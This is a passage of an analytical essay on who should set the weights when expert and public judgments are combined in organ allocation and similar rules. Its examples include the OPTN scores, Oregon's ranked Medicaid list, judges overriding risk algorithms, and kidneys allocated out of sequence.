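In the kidney exercise, professionals outnumbered patients and the public by about eight to one. Larkin warns that the overall ratings lean towards hospital staff and that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. According to OPTN meeting notes (2023), a liver committee member asked whether the 1,033 people in the liver exercise were enough, given how many more people transplantation affects, and whether children and intestine patients had been properly represented.

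The OPTN also calculated results with every role counting equally, but this correction was not neutral. The liver exercise had five groups, so its four laboratory professionals had 20% of the influence, as much as its 429 patients and caregivers. Professionals made up three of the five groups, so equal weighting raised their combined share from 46% to 60%. The share of patients and caregivers fell by half. If the OPTN had counted all professionals as one group, each of the three resulting groups would have had a third of the influence.

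The liver results were much the same either way. Urgent patients and children ranked highest overall, and waiting time and closeness to the donor ranked lowest. Cafarella and McDermott found only modest differences between the roles, and these did not always separate professionals from everyone else. Hospital professionals and the general public ranked children slightly above urgent patients, while patients, caregivers and the staff who recover organs did the reverse. The clearest difference concerned past organ donors. Hospital and recovery staff ranked them above patients who are biologically hard to match, while patients and the public ranked them below.

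It is harder to tell how far the groups agreed about kidneys. Larkin wrote in April 2022 that the weights varied between groups. In August, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) described the results of the same exercise as generally consistent. In both reports, patients who could no longer get dialysis ranked first and those who lived near the donor ranked last. The groups could well agree on what ranked first and last and still differ on the weights, but a committee told that the groups are consistent has less reason to ask whose weights it is using.

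### The committee and the board

None of these results was binding. Larkin and White say the kidney and pancreas committees used the weights to guide simulations, not as a prescription. If a committee is free to depart from participants' answers, it decides how much influence the participants have.

Committees also chose which features participants could compare. The liver committee left out expected survival after a transplant, so participants could not support it in the exercise. Cafarella and McDermott report that patients and donor families then asked strongly for it in written comments. The committee reconsidered and again left it out, partly because it thought the available predictions of long-term survival were not good enough and partly because other rules already discouraged futile transplants. Those reasons may be medically sound, but leaving survival out means that no value of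 w can give it any weight.

The composite score for lungs, in use since March 2023, has changed in a way that participants did not ask for. In November 2025 the OPTN's board voted to give more weight to placing lungs efficiently, which mostly means closer to the donor. A caregiver objected, in a comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, that the board had taken five points from categories about patients' medical condition. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* names height, antibodies and blood type among the categories that lost points.

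The board acted under an emergency procedure that allowed it to take public comment afterwards, according to a meeting summary from the OPTN (2026). The new weights were in effect by May 2026, and HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the network, gave people until July 3 to comment. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the medical experts on the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The foundation is campaigning against the change, so this is one side's account.

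The board raised the weight of efficient placement, apparently against its own specialists' advice, although participants from the transplant community had ranked it lowest in the lung, kidney and pancreas exercises. The board had a reason that participants could not have considered when they compared two otherwise identical patients. HRSA had found that hospitals and recovery staff were skipping patients on the list more often. The rise coincided with the new lung scores, but that does not prove that long distances caused it.

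The change may also lead to more deaths. Before the scores took effect, simulations in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) linked a higher weight on efficiency to more deaths, especially when that weight exceeded 10% of the total. Weighing those deaths against the benefit of a system that people follow more reliably is partly a value judgment, which the board made in this case.

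Work on the other organs has slowed. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the OPTN to pause related work on composite scores until it had dealt with the skipped patients, so the kidney and liver exercises seem to have produced no rule so far.

### Who chooses the shares

Someone has to choose the weight w. Nobody can measure whether the public or the experts judge better, so that person needs some other reason for the choice. Asking either group to set w doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide which group to ask.

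When each group gets an equal share, the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined, as the example of the four laboratory professionals shows. Equal shares look fair because they favour no group by name, but an organisation could give doctors more influence by listing surgeons, physicians and nurses separately.

Letting participants vote on the shares worked well at 412 Food Rescue, where even the donors thought that donors should have the least say. Who runs the vote matters little when people agree to have less influence than others. The method works much less well when groups want power for themselves. Suppose 900 lay people propose a public share of 0.9 and 20 doctors propose 0.1. The average of all 920 proposals is 0.88, so the larger group largely sets the shares, even though weighting was meant to replace a head count. Averaging the two groups' proposals gives 0.5, but that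 assumes equal shares from the start.

Another organisation also cannot simply copy the charity's figures. In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) complain that most methods for involving stakeholders in AI are still tied to one setting.

Giving each group a different share of influence on each question seems the most reasonable option. Doctors could have most of the influence over how much a patient's expected survival should count, and the public could have most of it over how much dependents should count. This fits the preference of the kidney doctors who wanted to leave societal concerns to policy makers. But the questions are not independent, because a weight matters only in comparison with the others. Suppose the public would weight years of life gained at 0.6 and dependents at 0.4, and doctors would choose 0.9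 and 0.1. If the public has a 20% share on years gained and a 90% share on dependents, the combined weights are 0.84 and 0.37. Dependents then count for 44% as much as years gained, although the public wanted 67%. The doctors have reduced the relative importance of dependents mostly through their 80% share on years gained.

Officials can sometimes avoid choosing an exact weight by calculating which weights would change the decision. In the example with patients A, B and C, they don't need to settle whether the public should have 20% or 40% of the influence, because B gets the single kidney either way. Between 40% and 60% the recipient changes, so if people disagree about those two shares, someone with the authority to decide has to pick one. Fixing w before anyone has seen the groups' scores would at least stop that person from choosing a share because it favors a particular patient.

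## How experts correct an aggregated result

When the American board raised the weight on placing lungs efficiently, it changed a number in a finished score. Experts can also moderate a result much earlier, even before anyone has answered a question. The table lists six ways to do this, from earliest to latest.

| What experts do | What they need to justify | How the public can lose its say |
|---|---|---|
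| Choose the features that people compare | Each omission and addition | Nobody can support a feature that is missing |
| Screen the answers | The standard for a bad answer | Experts discard answers they disagree with |
| Impose hard constraints | Why no preference could outweigh the condition | The constraints settle so many cases that preferences rarely matter |
| Change the weights | The size of the change | A feature still counts officially, but too little to affect anyone |
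| Reorder the list | Each move | Many small moves add up to a different list |
| Reject the result | Why it is unusable, and what replaces it | The replacement may owe nothing to the public |

Early changes are harder to notice. Older patients can see when a committee moves them down a published list, and they can complain. But if the committee never asked about dependents, parents have no earlier result to compare with the final rule.

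### Choosing the questions and screening the answers

The kidney researchers dropped dependents because few participants had thought of them. Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher on the kidney team, and Skorburg propose a check on this kind of editing in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). Researchers would still merge duplicate features, clarify vague ones, and add any that ethicists consider relevant but participants forgot. They would then show the edited list to new participants, who could add or remove features.

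This produces separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. In the team's preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant should count, and the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion and wealth. Dependents, violent crime and mental health were controversial. Listing dependents as controversial describes the public's view better than leaving them out did, but someone still has to decide what to do with controversial features.

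Experts can next intervene when the answers arrive. The 289 people who chose between kidney patients took between 1.5 and 38.5 minutes, so the fastest spent at most about three seconds on each of the 28 pairs. A researcher could reasonably discard such answers as careless, whichever patients the person chose. But discarding everyone who seemed to blame heavy drinkers would raise the same problem as screening for prejudice in collective reflective equilibrium. Setting the minimum time before looking at the answers would stop researchers from choosing one that gives the result they like.

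### What happens when experts delete drinking

Experts can reconsider which features should count after they see the result. Suppose transplant doctors object to counting how much patients drank before diagnosis, because they think it punishes people for being ill. The program must then treat heavy and light drinkers alike, which reduces the eight kinds of patient to four.

Averaging the shares of the merged profiles gives a simple estimate of the new ranking. Young, healthy patients won 94.0% of their comparisons if they were light drinkers and 63.2% if heavy drinkers, an average of about 79%. The table shows these averages for the other profiles, and for removing cancer or age instead of drinking.

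| Feature removed | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | young, healthy (79%) | young, cancer (60%) | old, healthy (40%) | old, cancer (21%) |
| Cancer | young, light drinker (85%) | young, heavy drinker (53%) | old, light drinker (46%) | old, heavy drinker (15%) |
| Age | light drinker, healthy (75%) | light drinker, cancer (57%) | heavy drinker, healthy (43%) | heavy drinker, cancer (25%) |

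Once the doctors remove drinking as a factor, every young patient ranks above every old one. The original ranking had one exception, in which a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank came ahead of a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The doctors wanted only to stop penalising drinkers, but they have also made age decisive. Participants' average preference for the young is the same as before, but differences in drinking can no longer help outweigh it.

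Someone who shared the German commission's view might want to remove age. This has a similar side effect, because every light drinker then ranks above every heavy drinker. An expert who deletes a feature therefore has to defend the new ranking as well as the deletion.

These averages are only estimates. Participants who knew nothing about a patient's drinking might have guessed at it, or paid more attention to the cancer. But a second set of scores from Freedman and colleagues supports the same order. Here each feature multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, about 0.29 for past cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.089 for being 70. (The published table seems to list several of these scores beside the wrong profiles, since the score beside the patient who differs from the favourite only in age is the product of the other two factors. Listing the scores by profile number removes the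 contradiction.) Without drinking, the young patients score 1 without past cancer and 0.29 with it, while the 70-year-olds score 0.089 and 0.026, so both young profiles again come first.

Asking people to compare the patients would be better than estimating their judgments. Four kinds of patient make only six pairs, and the original participants judged 28 pairs for a dollar.

### Adding a constraint

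Freedman and colleagues imposed the hard constraint that the program must always arrange the largest possible number of transplants. Experts who think the survey results put old or ill patients at too great a disadvantage could add another, such as requiring the program to match every kind of patient at least two-thirds as often as any other kind.

The adapted program would fail this test, because in simulation it matched patients with the best-liked profile nearly twice as often as those with the least-liked. To comply, it would sometimes have to pass over a higher-ranked patient. Unlike deleting a feature, the constraint would let the program follow the public's ranking whenever doing so stayed within the limit.

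The experts would have to explain why they chose two-thirds. A threshold of one half would change little or nothing, and requiring equal rates would stop the survey from affecting any group's overall chance of a transplant. They would also need to say which constraint comes first if protecting the least-liked patients ever meant doing fewer transplants.

### Changing the weights

In the survey, the most popular profile has a score of 1 and the least popular about 0.0028, a 361-fold difference. An expert might well object that no patient should count 361 times as much as another, and so bring the scores closer together. But doing this made little difference to who got a kidney in the simulation with evenly spaced scores from 1 to 0.993.

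If two tied solutions differ by one patient, the one with the higher-ranked patient wins, however small the gap in scores, but the size of the gaps can matter when the solutions differ by two or more patients. Suppose one solution gives kidneys to a patient of the top-ranked kind and one of the bottom-ranked kind, while another gives them to two patients of the second-ranked kind. The first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.472 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced scores. In the simulations, such cases were evidently too rare to have much effect, or they cancelled out. Experts who want to moderate a tie-breaking rule therefore usually have to change the order, the features or the constraints.

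Shrinking the gaps between scores would change the outcome far more in an exchange that only maximized the total score. With the original scores, a two-way trade between a top-ranked and a bottom-ranked patient (1.003) would beat a three-way trade among second-ranked patients (0.709). With the evenly spaced scores, the three-way trade would win by 2.997 to 1.993, and one more person would get a kidney.

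Unlike shrinking all the scores, changing the weight of one feature can change the order. In the version where being 70 multiplies a score by 0.089, halving the weight of age replaces that factor with its square root, about 0.298, because applying the square root twice gives the full penalty. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank would then rise from fourth place to second, just ahead of the young light drinker with past cancer (0.291). Cutting the weight by only a tenth would leave the order unchanged. A committee could describe either change as a modest reduction in the importance of age, so it should also publish the resulting order.

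### Reordering or rejecting the ranking

With eight kinds of patient, experts could also move one up or down in the ranking by hand and explain why. This gives them the most control, and each move is easy to see. But they have to apply their reasons consistently. If a doctor moves a young patient up because skin cancer in remission is rarely deadly, the same reason applies to the old patient with the same history.

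Rejecting the survey altogether would bring back the standard program, which matched every kind of patient at about the same rate. Some people would consider that fairer, but choosing that program is still a value judgment, because it gives no weight to age, health or past behaviour and lets details of the software break ties between individual patients.

### Oregon ranks its treatments

Oregon used nearly all of these methods on a much longer list. In 1989 its legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank the treatments that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, might cover. The state wanted to insure everyone below the federal poverty line and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. Legislators would decide how far down the list to fund treatments, but could not change the order.

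According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the 11 commissioners were five doctors, a public health nurse, a social services worker and four consumers of health care. They consulted the public through hearings, community meetings and a telephone survey. More than 1,500 people attended the 12 hearings. The 47 community meetings produced an unranked list of 13 values, such as prevention, equity and quality of life. Those who came to these meetings did not represent the people the plan would affect most, since more than half worked in health care and fewer than a tenth were poor. In the survey, 1,001 people rated 23 symptoms and six limitations on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

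The commission ranked treatments itself rather than asking the public to do so. It combined the survey's ratings with doctors' estimates of what each treatment would achieve. Its first ranking was by cost relative to benefit, which favoured cheap remedies for small problems. For example, a $100 treatment that improves health by two points costs $50 per point, while a $10,000 treatment that improves it by 50 points costs $200 per point. The $100 treatment therefore ranks higher, although it does far less for the patient.

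Bob DiPrete and Darren Coffman both worked on the Oregon plan. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, they recall that treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

The commission abandoned this ranking. *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries, attributes the decision to a public outcry, while DiPrete and Coffman say the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. Both may be true. If so, the commissioners were correcting their own formula more than the public's values, because the people who said how bad a symptom would be had not agreed that cost should count for so much.

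### The second list

The commissioners next sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories themselves. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, and those that do little or nothing for quality of life came last.

To rank the categories, the commissioners grouped the 13 public values under three headings: value to society, value to an individual who needs the service, and importance to a basic package of care. Each commissioner gave every heading a weight of up to 100, then scored every category from 1 to 10 under each heading. A category's total was the sum of its weighted scores, averaged over the 11 commissioners.

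The commission's report gives the example of a hypothetical commissioner who scores infertility services 2 for value to society, 10 for value to the individual and 1 for importance to basic care. If this commissioner weights the headings 50, 20 and 30, the total is 330. With weights of 20, 60 and 20, the same scores give 660. The commissioners could not tell from the public's list of values which weights were right. How they grouped the values also affected the result, because they put prevention and quality of life under all three headings but equity under only one. Infertility services ultimately ranked 15th.

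The survey's ratings entered only at the next step, when the commission ranked treatments within a category by net benefit:

net benefit = average health with treatment − average health without treatment.

Suppose 80% of treated patients recover fully (100 points) and 20% keep a symptom that the public rates at 60. Their average score is 92. Without treatment, 30% recover, 50% keep the symptom and 20% die (0 points), for an average of 60. The net benefit of treatment is 32 points.

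Finally, commissioners moved by hand any item whose position failed a test of "reasonableness". They considered cost, effectiveness, how common the condition was, and what would happen to patients and public health without treatment. For instance, they thought it made no sense to rank treatment for an advanced disease above measures that would have prevented it. The finished list had 709 items, and the state proposed to pay for the first 587.

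After these steps, the survey had very little influence on the list. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a federal evaluation of the plan, concludes that net benefit was not an important determinant of the final order. The Office of Technology Assessment, which was responsible for the evaluation, explained why in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992). The evidence on what treatments achieve was far too limited for a scientific ranking, so the order ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgments. The agency nevertheless thought that the list as a whole was neither irrational nor discriminatory, and that Oregonians seemed to find it acceptable. Accepting a list that their answers hardly influenced doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

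### Removing the survey

Because Medicaid is partly federal, Oregon needed permission from the federal government. Federal lawyers objected that the survey might have introduced prejudice against disabled people into the ranking, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. They had a point, because people without disabilities often misjudge life with one. As DiPrete and Coffman recount, the commission had to remove the survey data and could use only two objective factors: whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs.

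These two factors were not enough to produce a list that the commissioners could defend. According to the *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, the commissioners adjusted about 75% of the items by hand after a computer had sorted them by the two factors. The adjusted list took effect in February 1994. Deleting the survey to remove the possible bias of its 1,001 respondents therefore gave the 11 commissioners much more influence. The commissioners may have been less biased than the respondents, but nobody had tested whether they were.

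DiPrete and Coffman argue that the public's values still influenced the list, because the commissioners applied what they had learned from the meetings, hearings and survey. This is plausible but hard to check, because a treatment's move up the list doesn't show whether the commissioner was remembering a public meeting or following a personal conviction.

In 2006 the commission turned part of this judgment into a formula. It gave each of nine new categories a weight, such as 100 for maternity and newborn care and 40 for treating fatal conditions. It then multiplied the weight by scores for the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. If every patient needs the service, a maternity service with an impact of 8 and an effectiveness of 3 scores 100 × 8 × 3, or 2,400. A treatment for a fatal condition with an impact of 18 and an effectiveness of 4 scores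 40 × 18 × 4, or 2,880, so it ranks higher despite its category's lower weight. The State of Oregon's *prioritization methodology* says that the weights placed most services appropriately, though commissioners still moved some by hand. Anyone who disagrees with the weight of 40 can recalculate the list with another number.

### Predicting what people would choose without mistakes

Oregon's commissioners replaced many of the computed positions with their own judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg instead want experts to estimate what the public would choose if it were informed, clear-headed and impartial. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans did not know the facts about capital punishment and would find it unacceptable if they did. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that a 1976 study confirmed this.

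In their proposal, a program first learns to predict each participant's choices between kidney patients. Researchers then run experiments to correct the predictions for three kinds of error:

- For ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
- For confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features, and look for features that matter only when there is a lot to read.
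- For bias, they hide features such as race that participants themselves reject. They also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike are equally likely to get a kidney, because a feature such as a postcode can bring race back in.

One name for the result is "artificial improved democracy". A program built this way might help a transplant surgeon who has to choose a recipient at three in the morning, with no time to read the patients' charts. The surgeon would still decide, but if the program's answer differed, that would be a reason to think again or ask a colleague.

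This approach is attractive because it corrects people by their own standards, since hardly anyone wants to judge from ignorance or prejudice. Suppose an experiment showed that participants stop counting past skin cancer against patients once they learn the prognosis. The corrected ranking would then match the earlier table that leaves out cancer, where every young patient ranks above every old one. Doctors who reached this ranking by removing cancer as a factor themselves would have to defend making age decisive, but here they could say that informed participants would have chosen it.

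The method gives experts much less power to change how drinking counts. In the survey that collected features, far more answers favoured counting behaviour that affects health than opposed it. Blaming heavy drinkers is therefore probably not a bias by the participants' own standards, so an expert who thinks blame has no place in medicine could not use the method to remove it. This limit stops experts from overriding the public merely because they disagree with it, but it also leaves unpopular patients without protection when most people do not regard their own attitude as prejudice.

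Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not run all of these experiments. They admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context, and that some indirect bias would remain. They don't claim that ideal judges would always be right.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has actually made the corrected judgments. If researchers can inform a random sample of the public, they could use that sample's answers instead of a prediction. A prediction is more useful when they can't ask again, or want to correct several errors at once. But corrections made together may work against each other, which testing each one separately would not reveal. For example, giving people more information may make them less ignorant but also more confused.

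### Safeguards on the experts

The most common safeguard is to publish reasons. Oregon's commission published its general criteria, but its 1991 list gave only each item's category number, not its net benefit. Readers could see that an item had left its category, but not where the formula would have put it or why the commissioners had moved it. Printing the computed position, the final position and a short reason side by side would have fixed this.

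The reasons experts give also show what kind of correction they are making. According to the National Academies' *Priority Setting and Value-Based Insurance Design*, a later chair compared the commission's work to gardening, partly because the commission corrects errors in the list. The comparison suits changes such as moving cochlear implants up after evidence on their results improved, because other doctors can check that evidence. It suits the hand adjustments of the early 1990s less well, because many of them must have reflected judgments about which illnesses matter most.

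Another safeguard is to limit in advance what experts may change. Oregon's law (OregonLaws, *ORS 414.690*) requires public meetings and forbids other state agencies to alter the list. These rules protect the commission from political pressure, but they do not stop it from departing from what the public said.

A rule could limit how many pairs of profiles the experts may reverse. The eight kidney profiles form 28 pairs. Deleting cancer reverses one pair, deleting drinking reverses three, and deleting age reverses five. Each deletion also turns four pairs into ties. If the experts could reverse no more than three pairs, they could delete cancer or drinking without further approval, but not age. This count is crude, since reversing one pair may matter much more than reversing another, but it stops many small changes from adding up to a new list, and everyone can verify it. It works only if someone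 sets the limit before the experts see the ranking.

Experts can also ask the public to review their changes. They could show a new sample of people the original ranking, the corrected one and the reasons for the correction, then ask which ranking they prefer. Participants who had supported deleting drinking as a factor might change their minds when they saw that age now decided everything. This review takes time, and it has to happen before the rule takes effect. The American lung board invited comments only after voting for its new weights, so patients could object but couldn't stop the change before the vote.

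When experts and the public disagree about values, the best safeguard is a new public vote on the experts' correction. A vote is a poor safeguard when the experts are protecting a minority, because a majority that ranked disabled patients last out of prejudice may reject the correction. A legislature or court should set that protection in advance as a hard constraint, so that it doesn't depend on the majority's approval or on which experts sit on the committee.

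## When experts override single decisions

A rule that experts and the public have both approved will sometimes produce a result that neither group wanted, because the people who wrote it described patients by a few features and could not foresee every case. Suppose the patient at the top of a kidney list lives in a city where a blizzard has closed the airport. If the organ coordinator still sends her the kidney, it will spoil on the way. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers have to write in general terms, so a judge facing an unusual case should decide it as the lawmaker would have if he had been there.

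Professionals can correct a single decision only if they have permission to override the system. But a doctor can also use that permission to favour patients whom the rule's authors chose not to favour.

### Why a professional might depart from the rule

| Reason | Example | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | The file lists a patient as healthy, but her cancer has returned | Repeat the test |
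| The rule leaves out something relevant | A blizzard has closed the airport | Ask the rule's authors, or the public, whether it should count |
| The professional rejects the rule's values | A doctor puts a father ahead of a childless man, although the authors decided that parenthood should not count | Ask the doctor, who may not admit it |

A doctor who corrects a fact applies the agreed values to accurate information. The coordinator who redirects the kidney in a blizzard considers something that the people who wrote the rule would have included if they had thought of it. Only the doctor who moves the father up replaces the agreed values with her own. Doing so could be right if, for example, a rule ranked disabled patients last out of prejudice. But she should say openly that she objects to the rule, so that others can decide whether to change it.

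It can be hard to tell whether a rule leaves out a feature by oversight or by choice. The British kidney rules, for example, give no points for being a parent. A doctor might say that the people who wrote the rules forgot about parents, but if they discussed parents and decided to leave them out, she is overruling them. Committees could settle many such disputes by publishing a list of the features they considered and rejected.

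Records of overrides rarely show the expert's reason. When American organ coordinators skip a patient, they enter a code. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that identify improper skipping, including "operational", "donor medical urgency" and "other". A coordinator could enter "operational" because of a blizzard or to hide a favour for a surgeon. Researchers therefore have to infer people's reasons from the pattern of their decisions.

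### Screeners who were shown the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each family's risk. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether the staff could tell which scores were wrong. The program did influence the staff's decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had heard the caller's account, which presumably helped them notice when a score didn't fit.

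This is good evidence that professionals can detect factual errors, but not that overrides help on balance, because staff may also override correct scores. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Staff override 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They correct 30 mistakes but introduce 95 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115, even though staff were six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

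In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that staff override, and f the share of right ones that they override. If every mistake is equally bad and an override always reverses the outcome, overrides reduce the number of mistakes only when

h / f > (1 − e) / e.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for people to improve its results by overriding it. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, overrides reduce errors only when staff are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If 30% are wrong, a little over twice as likely is enough.

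### Bail judges

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges in one US city who overrode the algorithm, from October 2016 onwards, did better or worse than it would have done.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released, so Angelova and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges largely by chance. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release a larger share than others. This let the researchers estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

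The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but the successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

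The test counts only misconduct before trial. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk mother because jail would put her children into care, and she then misses her hearing. The study would count the release as a poor prediction, though the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and thought the children mattered more. The researchers have a partial reply, because the law limits the grounds on which these judges may override a recommendation, and a judge who goes beyond those grounds is applying values that lawmakers did not authorise. But the result doesn't show how many of the poor overrides were errors of fact.

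### Who gains when judges depart

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for lower-risk defendants. Judges had already been seeing risk scores for some time. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just above and below the cut-off for this recommendation, before and after it began. The recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the predictions themselves had not changed. Albright suggests that the recommendation made leniency less risky for judges, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state had recommended release.

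A low rate of overrides doesn't show that professionals agree with a system's values, because they may be following it to protect themselves from blame. Yet Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendations very often. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the state's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37.

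In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

When judges in Virginia departed from risk scores, young defendants benefited most. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the state's use of the scores in sentencing people for serious crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that these systematic departures suggest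 the judges had objectives besides those of the algorithm.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less to blame for what they do. Virginia's risk score measured only the danger of reoffending, so a judge who also considered blame was arguably restoring an accepted value that the tool left out, rather than imposing a personal one. The same freedom to override let judges in Kentucky treat Black defendants more harshly, which no accepted principle of bail supports. Anyone who wants to permit the Virginia departures and prevent the Kentucky ones needs to know why judges made them.

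### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many governments nevertheless treat a person's power to override as the main safeguard. Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make matters worse, because they give officials a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm by blaming the employee who failed to step in.

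The Allegheny screeners did notice some errors, which contradicts the strongest version of this claim. But the bail study supports Green's practical point that a government should test whether its staff improve on an algorithm before relying on their oversight. Green proposes making this a legal requirement. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

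Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, but in more detail than most laws. Companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

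These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as policing and access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A kidney points table written by people may not be covered at all, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

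Article 14 guarantees that somebody can reverse a decision. It does not specify which reasons are acceptable or require the person to record theirs. A hospital could comply fully while its doctors used this power to favour patients they liked.

### American organs that bypass the list

Organ allocation in the United States shows what can happen when overrides become routine. When someone donates organs after death, a computer ranks the matching patients by the agreed allocation score or classes. One of the country's 55 organ procurement organisations, nonprofits that recover and distribute organs, must then offer each organ to the patients in that order. If the organisation skips patients in a way the policy does not allow, officials call this allocation out of sequence.

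This was once rare. The table's figures for all organs come from Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, and Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Its kidney figures come from Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) and Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*. The studies used different definitions, so small differences between their figures mean little.

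| Organs | Period | Share allocated out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2019 | about 1% |
| All | 2024 | about 18% |
| All | June 2025 | 15.2% |
| Kidneys | 2020 | 2% (342 transplants) |
| Kidneys | 2023 | 16% (2,927) |
| Kidneys | 2024 | 22.6% (4,595) |

The usual justification for offering a kidney out of order is that it will go to waste if coordinators spend hours offering it to patients whose doctors keep refusing it. That would be a good reason, since the list exists to get organs to patients. Federal rules allow a transplant hospital to give an organ to a different patient to avoid wasting it, but the OPTN reports that, according to federal lawyers, this does not let procurement organisations make offers out of order.

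The evidence suggests that many of these kidneys were not about to be discarded. According to Yu, the median place at which organisations left the list fell from 393rd to 28th. Coordinators may have learned to recognise hard-to-place kidneys sooner, but cases in which only one of a donor's two kidneys went out of sequence also rose 17-fold after 2020. A donor's kidneys are often of similar quality, so it is difficult to see why coordinators could so often place one in order but not the other.

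More skipping has not led to less waste nationally, either. Hooper Lundy reports that the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while skipping increased nearly ninefold. Skipping could still be useful. The government was pressing organisations to place more organs, and if they responded by recovering more kidneys of doubtful quality, both skipping and discards would rise.

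### Who loses

At 15, Marcus Edsall-Parr had spent nearly ten years on the waiting list and was first in line for a perfectly matched kidney, but he was skipped and it went to a middle-aged man 3,557 places below him. *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation that appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes his case. The Times found that over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped. Some of their doctors might have refused the organ anyway, but they never got to decide.

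The investigation also found that procurement organisations steered organs to selected hospitals. *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than a dozen hospitals kept "hot lists" of preferred patients. In research presented in 2025 and reported by ConsultantLive, Sidian Lin of Harvard found that skipping patients on liver waiting lists benefited a small group of transplant centres at the expense of the centres that were bypassed. The kidney study summarised by Hooper Lundy found marked socioeconomic differences in who received kidneys out of sequence.

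These coordinators probably wanted to place organs quickly and avoid a long night of phone calls, and few can have meant to reject the values behind the list. But a coordinator who regularly puts speed before urgency and waiting time is following different priorities from the agreed ones, whether or not she sees it that way.

### What regulators had done by late 2026

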